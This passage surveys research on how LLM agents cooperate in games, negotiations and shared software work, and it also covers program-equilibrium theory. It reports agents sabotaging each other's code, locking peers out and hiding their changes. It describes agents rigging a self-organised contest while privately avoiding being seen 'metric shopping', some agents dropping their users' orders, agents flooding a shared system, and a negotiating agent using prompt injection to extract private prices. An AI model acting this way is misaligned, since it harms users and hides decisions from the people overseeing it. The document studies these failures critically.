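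The same models also responded differently to cooperative group members. Jung and colleagues formed groups of five copies of one model and instructed two of them to cooperate patiently and retaliate only mildly. The uninstructed copies of Qwen3-8B cooperated 14 points more than in a group without such members, and those of the DeepSeek model cooperated 12 points more. The uninstructed copies of Llama and Gemma cooperated 12 and 9 points less, respectively. Adding a few dependable cooperators to a group may therefore raise or lower cooperation among the other agents, depending on the model.

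All the models cooperated more with strangers that had a good record. Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo, which Jung and colleagues class as reasoning models, cooperated 53 points more with these strangers than with those that had a bad record. The difference was 37 points for Llama and Gemma. Telling the reasoning models that future partners would see their move raised their cooperation by another 12 points.

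### Strategies that models write

An agent could also choose its whole strategy in advance, as Axelrod's entrants did. In *Will systems of LLM agents cooperate*, Willis and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned the strategies into programs. They then simulated a population of 12 agents in which successful attitudes replaced others until only one was left.

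*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with newer Western models, and *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) with Chinese ones. Both papers ran every population 500 times, with 1,000 rounds per match. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. In the versions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

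| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance alone* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (Willis) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Willis) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
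| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance for every model. Errors removed much of cooperation's advantage, as they do for tit-for-tat, and gave aggression the advantage for three of the Chinese models.

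The models' cooperative strategies did better than their aggressive ones, possibly because the aggressive ones were poorly designed. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated and averaged 1 point a round, while its cooperative strategies averaged 2.3. These results do not show that the models prefer to cooperate, because the researchers told them which attitude each strategy should take.

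Letting the models revise their strategies made aggression more successful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the average payoff of the aggressive ones rose from 61% of the cooperative ones' payoff to 91%. Aggressive strategies then took over in 23% of populations that started with equal shares of each type, up from 2%, and in 59% of those that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. A developer who lets an agent refine its own bargaining strategy could see a similar change.

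Translating the strategies into code also affects the results. In the study of Western models, each developer's model translated its own strategies, so differences in coding skill could be mistaken for differences in strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar used one translator, GPT-5.4 Mini, for all the Chinese models. When he retranslated a tenth of the strategies with another model, cooperation became the most common winner in nine of twelve cases, up from six. The success of aggressive strategies barely changed, so that result is more reliable.

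Larger populations may behave differently. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents that could copy each other's strategies, and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

### Does better reasoning make models less cooperative?

Li and Shirado argue that stronger reasoning lowers cooperation, as do Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a study of public goods games. In these games, players pay into a shared pot that grows before everyone gets an equal share, so each player does best by paying nothing and taking a share of what others pay.

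Jung and colleagues recorded reasoning that could produce this effect. Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points on average and defecting would earn 4p + 1, so it defected. The calculation is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed, even though defecting now may make the partner less likely to cooperate later.

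If so, telling the model which problem to solve should help. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extorters rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. They tried the reminder on only one reasoning model, so it may not work as well on other reasoning models.

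Extended thinking made almost no difference to how often models cooperated in Affonso's data, which include the same models with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 39% of cases in one mode and 40% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. This is a cleaner test than comparing a reasoning model with an older one, which cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because the two also differ in their other training.

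Models can also defect without extended reasoning. Two non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano, cooperated in only 8.3% and 15.1% of cases, respectively. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, still cooperated in Pal and colleagues' games until a known last round.

Affonso's test does not rule out that training a model to reason could make it less cooperative even when it answers at once. This version of the claim remains possible because both modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same trained model. The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models is consistent with it, but GPT-4.1 Nano already cooperated far less than GPT-4o mini, and Google's models became more cooperative as they became more capable.

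### What these games can show

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat the standard advice. Neutral labels such as L and R don't fully prevent this, because the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also familiar. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same rule when the payoffs or the length changed, which looks more like a remembered script than a calculation. But Gemini 2.5 Flash responded sensibly to different chances of the game ending, so memory can't explain all of the models' behaviour. A model that plays the textbook game well may still fail to recognise the same dilemma in a dispute about late pumps.

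The wording of the task can matter more than the choice of model. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost every time. When the added sentence instead told the models to collect points without exploiting anyone, Claude and GPT-4o always cooperated.

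An instruction to maximise points should not have this effect, because cooperating earns far more than defecting in a long match against tit-for-tat. The three models seem to have read it as an instruction to be selfish. Telling a purchasing agent to earn as much as possible for its principal may therefore make it cheat even when cheating loses money. But Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their score, and those models usually cooperated.

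Studies can report conflicting results for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longest matches but in 28.5% of cases in Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always cooperated with a cooperative counterpart in Pal and colleagues' basic experiment, but only 14% of the time in Affonso's games. Affonso combined ten games and used a different set of opponents, so the results could all be correct. A cooperation rate describes a model in a particular set-up, so it can't be assumed to hold for a purchasing agent with other instructions and counterparts.

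None of these studies tested more recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol or Mythos 5. Cooperation changed so much between earlier versions from the same developer that their results are no basis for inferring how the newer models would play.

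## Negotiation, markets and conflicts over shared work

In the repeated games, an agent had two moves and both sides knew the payoffs. A purchasing agent negotiating the price of 200 pumps can offer any amount and say anything between offers, and it doesn't know what the seller would accept. Agents in a shared workspace may not know that others are working there. In both settings, it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperating with a counterpart or giving in to it.

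### How bargaining differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the manufacturer will pay at most $120 a pump and the seller will accept no less than $90. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a surplus of $30 a pump to divide, or $6,000 for the whole order. A price of $105 splits the surplus evenly. At $114 the buyer gets $6 a pump, or 20% of the surplus, and the seller gets $24.

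Each side knows only its own limit. If the manufacturer's limit were $80, no price would suit both, and the right outcome would be no deal. The agents have to work out whether a deal is possible from each other's offers and messages, but a seller's agent can write that its costs are $110 whether or not that is true. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a relevant 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no trading rule can secure every such deal without an outside subsidy or forcing someone to trade at a loss. Even two faultless negotiators will therefore miss some good deals.

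In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating benefits its counterpart by more than it loses, but a price concession only transfers money from one side to the other. If the buyer's agent pays $114 when the seller would have taken $105, it moves $1,800 from its principal to the seller and creates no additional value. The concession counts as cooperation only if it saves a deal that would otherwise have failed.

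Suppose the buyer's agent can make one final offer. The seller may refuse a profitable price, hoping for a better one, so the agent estimates how likely the seller is to accept. The table shows expected gains per pump.

| Final offer | Chance of acceptance | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60% | $12.00 | $6.00 | $18.00 |
| $105 | 90% | $13.50 | $13.50 | $27.00 |
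| $110 | 95% | $9.50 | $19.00 | $28.50 |

Raising the offer from $100 to $105 helps both sides. Raising it again to $110 increases their combined gain by $1.50 but leaves the buyer, a manufacturer, $4 worse off. An agent that cared equally about both sides would offer $110, and the manufacturer would be right to object.

Concessions create more value when a deal covers several issues. Say that delivery in six weeks instead of two saves the seller $8 a pump and costs the manufacturer $3. If the buyer's agent accepts the slower delivery in exchange for $5 off the price, the manufacturer gains $2 a pump and the seller $3. Negotiators call this logrolling. Once the agents have agreed on terms, they still face the original prisoner's dilemma, because either can break the agreement.

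### Fifteen thousand negotiations between five models

Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 bargain over 600 items. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Both sides could profit from a deal on 400 of the items, but any deal on the other 200 would lose money for at least one side. The seller posted a price first, and the agents then had up to ten rounds to bargain. They made binding offers through a separate tool, so a price mentioned in conversation did not count as an offer. Each agent's prompt stated its price limit, forbade loss-making deals and gave advice on bargaining.

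The table covers the items with a profitable price. The shares are averages over the deals that the agents reached.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals reached as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
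| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, cutting the gap between its price and its limit by an average of 55% each round. At that rate, a pump seller with a limit of $90 that opened at $270 would drop to $171 and then to $126. After these two large concessions, its price would still be too high for the manufacturer to accept. The size of an agent's concessions is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative it is, unless one also knows its opening offer.

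Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, and its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, against 7.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its share was lowest, at 17%, when its spending limit was in the bottom fifth, and rose to 30% in the top fifth, where the gap between the two sides' limits was usually wider. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% at every spending level. A developer that tested an agent only on expensive purchases could miss how much worse it does on cheaper ones.

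Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers earn less and close fewer deals. Their evidence is good for the first claim but weaker for the second, because they measured concessions only in negotiations that ended in a deal, and those measurements cannot explain why the others failed. A buyer that missed almost 14% of the profitable deals was also hardly accommodating in those cases. Impatience would explain both results, since an impatient agent either accepts or leaves quickly. The paper cites a study of 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient human buyers also got lower prices.

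The items with no profitable price tested whether an agent could refuse a deal. When o3 was the buyer, its counterparts sold at a loss in 5% of these negotiations. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, despite instructions not to and the option to leave at any time. As a seller, o3 never sold at a loss. Selling at a loss is the price-negotiation equivalent of the sucker's payoff, because the agent ends up worse off than with no deal.

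Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach two small open models to bargain. Training them to imitate a stronger model's transcripts roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share. The reward did not distinguish between sensible refusals and bad acceptances, so the models learned to close deals.

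More recent models probably bargain better than these five. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best language agents have reached MBA level. Its benchmark is built on business-school cases and 167 sessions between people at an elite business school.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

Whereas the Yale experiment gave all five models the same instructions, an MIT-led competition gave every agent the same model, GPT-4o mini, and let participants write the instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, modelled the contest on Axelrod's tournaments. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The last two covered several issues, so agents could trade concessions between issues (logrolling). The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's article from MIT's business school,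 *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and an interest in the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals in every scenario. They claimed less of the value in the deals they reached, while dominant agents claimed more. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down. They were no better at finding valuable trades, since their advantage in creating value disappeared when the researchers looked only at completed deals.

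Whether a warm agent earns more thus depends on how many deals its warmth saves. If it gains $12 a pump in 90% of its negotiations, it averages $10.80 across all of them. A tougher agent that gains $16 a pump does better only if it reaches a deal in more than 67.5% of its negotiations. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness and stay.

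Participants chose their own styles, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Every agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that may respond to politeness differently from other models. Still, the ruthless agents did not win, though many participants had expected them to.

One of the most successful agents at claiming value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to make its counterparts reveal private information. If the pump seller learns that the manufacturer's limit is $120, it can ask for $119 and take nearly all the surplus. The manufacturer can be friendly without losing money, but disclosing its limit could cost it almost $6,000. Walsh reports that the overall winner had its agent reason through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making any offer.

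### Agents that traded real belongings

The goods in both experiments were imaginary. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real possessions. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents posted items and haggled on the company's chat system without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

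Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the same market. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

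The people with Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the deals they got with Haiku. A manufacturer could similarly be satisfied with its purchasing agent for years while overpaying, unless it compared its prices with those another agent could get.

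Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices the employees had set, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of the aggressive instructions. The MIT results appear to conflict with this, possibly because the MIT contestants had days to refine their instructions and each of their agents took part in hundreds of negotiations. Project Deal had 69 participants, so it could detect only large effects.

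A larger sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), found that the choice of model made more difference to how well agents negotiated than their instructions did. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The main problem was that the agents did not know enough about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, an agent similarly bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

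An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants can also concede too much. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone. The agent talked the seller down from the usual $1,000 and accepted $900, which was still $400 more than the buyer hoped to pay. The article also reports that weaker sellers' agents lost up to 14% of their profit, compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

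### Which traits won deals and which lost money

The experiments suggest that an agent should be warm in tone and firm on price. Patience, a high opening price and small concessions by a buyer were associated with larger shares. Agents lost money when they conceded early or treated a limit as negotiable, and revealing the limit would have the same effect. The principal gained nothing in return for these losses, because the counterpart had not yet made its best offer.

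The evidence on aggressive offers is mixed. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and a set of purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although their counterparts often rejected them. The language models traded more conservatively. In the MIT contest, however, aggression tended to end in no deal at all. The results probably differ because a rejection does little harm if the agent can try again, or try someone else, but a lot if the counterpart leaves. A purchasing agent with six possible suppliers can therefore risk lower offers than one with a single supplier and a stopped production line.

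When o3 takes 77% of the surplus as a seller, it leaves 23% for the buyer. If every developer made its agents as tough as o3, principals as a group would gain only if more deals closed. A developer with customers on both sides of the market should therefore care more that Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86% of deals as a buyer than that it got 24% of the surplus.

### Agents that share a workspace

Agents working on the same software can't avoid the effects of each other's work, whereas someone who dislikes a price can leave. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game within 12 hours, using a shared code repository and a forum. In the largest groups, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and those running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

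Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on files other agents had written. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Working separately is a reasonable substitute for cooperation when the work divides cleanly, as bug-hunting does.

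Some resources can't be divided this way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate. Each could gain by asking more often than the others, so they flooded the system with automatic requests, some at 30 per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma like those in the earlier games, but the agents hadn't been told they were in one.

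### Three agents with incompatible orders

One Anthropic test, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use, gave agents goals that could not all be met. The researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine and could also change a shared one. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

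Each agent soon found its work overwritten. The agents took this for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own changes. They blocked each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code. This happened with every model tested.

The feud resembles the one between two tit-for-tat players after a bank error, except that all three agents were deliberately doing what their users had asked, and each one's work destroyed the others'. An agent that judged its peers only by the damage would have good evidence of hostility. To find the true explanation, it had to ask why a peer would keep installing a different language, and the obvious answer was that someone had told the peer to. Once the sabotage began, each agent also gave the others real grounds for suspicion.

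Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached some settlement within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had dozens of unresolved runs.

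In many of the successful runs, an agent recognised that the others had conflicting orders. These agents left apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on considering what the others are thinking and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It also depends on judging when to stop and defer to a human.

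The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos agents first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. More capable agents can lock out their peers faster, and Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often did so before turning to a peaceful solution. If the application had real customers, an hour of sabotage could do serious damage even if every agent apologised afterwards. A developer should count harmful actions as well as truces.

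### The contest the agents organised

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed settling the conflict themselves with a tournament. They would measure the application's performance in each language, and the winner would take over the codebase. The Rust agent expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

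An agent might agree to such a contest because fighting can leave its user worse off. Suppose getting the right language is worth 9 points to each user and each loses 2 points in a fight. If all three agents are equally likely to win, fighting yields 3 − 2 = 1 point on average and a fair contest yields 3. Even an agent with a 20% chance of winning a slanted contest can expect 1.8 points, which is more than the 1 point it can expect from fighting.

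The objection is that the agents had no authority to hold the contest. The losing agents' users had not agreed to it, and they may have had reasons for their orders that a speed test ignores. A company might want TypeScript because its staff can maintain it, for example. The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but that does not mean the agents should have decided which two. By handing over the codebase, the losing agents were generous to a peer at their users' expense, much like a buyer's agent that pays $114 without asking for anything.

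The objection is weaker if all three users work for one company, which has an interest in a single working application and might be happy with a performance test. Even then, someone at the company should know that the test took place and that one contestant helped pick the measures. The agents could have kept most of the contest's advantages by stopping the sabotage, saving all three versions and reporting the results to the people who gave the orders.

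## Cooperating only after inspecting the counterpart

A purchasing agent that will deal with a seller only once can't punish cheating by withholding later orders. It might still cooperate safely if it could read the seller's program before paying, and if the seller's program could read the agent's. Game theorists call this a program game. Each principal submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and both then make one move in the prisoner's dilemma.

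In the ordinary game, defecting earns more points because the seller's move doesn't depend on the buyer's. In a program game, the seller's move can depend on the buyer's program, so a manufacturer that replaces an honest program with a cheating one may lose the seller's cooperation and earn 1 point instead of the 5 it hoped for. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal can gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

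### Cooperating only with exact copies

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 with a short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, each earns 3 points. A principal that submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to papers from the 1980s.

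The copy-checker only compares two texts, so it doesn't need to understand code. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if two people write slightly different versions of it, their programs will defect against each other. The manufacturer and its supplier would have to agree on every character of the program in advance, and again after every update.

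### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

A more robust program checks what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). DUPOC cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Because a sound proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

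When the buyer and the seller both use one of these programs, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, as long as k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% predicted that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why the two programs cooperate. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A system can't normally prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, but it can for "both programs cooperate", because each program's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of that statement.

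The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this proves that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what L says, so these steps prove L.
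5. L therefore has a proof, and by steps 2 and 3 both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to reason endlessly about how the other reasons about it, because one finite proof covers both. The theorem doesn't give the proof's length, and trying every possible text takes time that grows exponentially with k. But Critch and colleagues note that the programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried this proof first.

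The result also holds when the programs' choices are somewhat random. If each program cooperates with probability 0.95 once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

### Programs that behave unexpectedly

The reverse of the proof-searcher cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the design looks friendlier. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem applies again, this time producing mutual defection. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to first switch from giving the benefit of the doubt to requiring proof of cooperation.

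Earlier work left open what happens when a proof-searcher, which cooperates only if it can prove its counterpart will cooperate, meets a trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove its counterpart will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The proof-searcher never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates and earns 0.

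Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents produced most of the 159,000 lines. The work also exposed a mistake about a program meant to pre-empt cheating by defecting if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove its condition for defecting, which makes defection self-fulfilling. A developer who added this rule as a precaution could end up with an agent that always defects.

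The ordinary proof-searcher cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it can't stop them from accumulating and attracting cheats. The same weakness undermines tit-for-tat in evolving populations. A variant called PrudentBot also requires proof that the counterpart would defect against a permanent defector. Unconditional cooperators fail this test, so PrudentBot defects against them and earns 5 points. Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population and so make it harder for defectors to survive. A manufacturer might not want its agent to cheat harmless sellers, even if doing so would help keep defectors out.

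### Programs that run each other

A program can also find out what its counterpart will do by running the counterpart's code. If both programs did only this, they would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart playing against it and copies the counterpart's move.

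When two such simulators meet, each level of simulation has probability e of being the last. The last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both sides cooperate. The chain averages three programs when e = 1/3 and 100 when e = 0.01.

A larger e saves computing time but makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the seller's program defects with a small probability d. A real defection against a cooperating buyer gains it T − R = 2 points, so it gains 2d on average. But the buyer's agent simulates the seller with probability 1 − e, sees a defection in a share d of those simulations, and then defects. Each time, the seller loses R − S = 3 points, or 3(1 − e)d on average. Cheating doesn't pay if

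3(1 − e) ≥ 2, or e ≤ 1/3.

A seller that always defects earns 5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e points, which is at most 3 if e ≤ 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so it applies, and it also deters every rate of defection in between. Oesterheld's 2022 paper gives a limit of 2/3 because it sets the temptation payoff at 4 instead of 5.

These limits match the thresholds for tit-for-tat, which deters occasional cheating only if the probability of another round is at least 2/3. Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit-for-tat because it also starts by cooperating and then copies its counterpart's last move, though the earlier rounds are simulated. Against a permanent defector, the simulator earns 0 with probability e and 1 otherwise. At e = 1/3 it averages 0.67, so its exploitability is a third of a point.

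The table shows what each program earns in a single game.

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a permanent defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Proof-searcher | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Simulator (e = 1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |

Developers don't all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld proved that proof-searchers, simulators and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot has to be relaxed because a simulator occasionally cooperates even with an agent that always defects. The copy-checker is the only method that can't cooperate with the others.

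Simulation gets harder with three or more parties. If a buyer, a seller and a courier each simulate the other two, each program starts 2(1 − e) new simulations on average. That is more than one if e is below 1/2, and the simulations can then multiply without end. Simulating one randomly chosen party avoids this but may not reveal whom to punish, because a seller that defects may only be responding to a defection by the courier. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that comparing texts can.

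### When an agent sees only part of its counterpart

A buyer will rarely see a seller's complete program. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial transparency by giving each program a probability for each counterpart it might face. A program cooperates only if it assigns a high enough total probability to counterparts it would cooperate with under full information. The researchers varied this required probability, which they call caution, and the level of transparency, which ranges from 0 (no information about the counterpart) to 1 (exact identification).

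The eight programs tested included unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors and proof-searchers. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

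These sharp thresholds come from a small set of programs and a mild dilemma, in which cheating was half as tempting, relative to the gains from cooperation, as with the customary payoffs. Some results also assume an answer to an unsolved question about how long it takes to prove that another program's search has failed. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

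Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about what the information must reveal. Suppose each principal can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the counterpart but makes a different move. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which means mutual defection. A buyer might know the seller's model, its developer and its score on a hundred tests. If none of these would change when the seller switched to shipping scrap, they can't support cooperation in a single deal.

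### Language models that submit programs

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can prove from them that it will honour a deal. Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical, and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. A buyer could simulate the seller's agent instead of seeking a proof, but would need the seller's model, its private instructions and the data it will see. The agent might also behave well only when it recognises a trial run.

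A model can instead write a short program that makes the decision for it. The counterpart's model can then read the program and form an informed opinion about what it will do, although reading it does not prove this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models do this with 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. With the programs' names hidden, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they scrambled every name in the code, it was still right 84% of the time, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Newer models would probably do better.

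The test is easier than the problem a buyer faces. A program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still cheat others, and nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader. The models also made more mistakes about programs that chose moves at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. Each agent then saw its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program, for ten versions in all.

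The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. This makes sense, because a program that can respond to its opponent's moves over ten rounds has little need to predict them. But it also means the experiment hardly tested inspection in a single deal, where it matters most.

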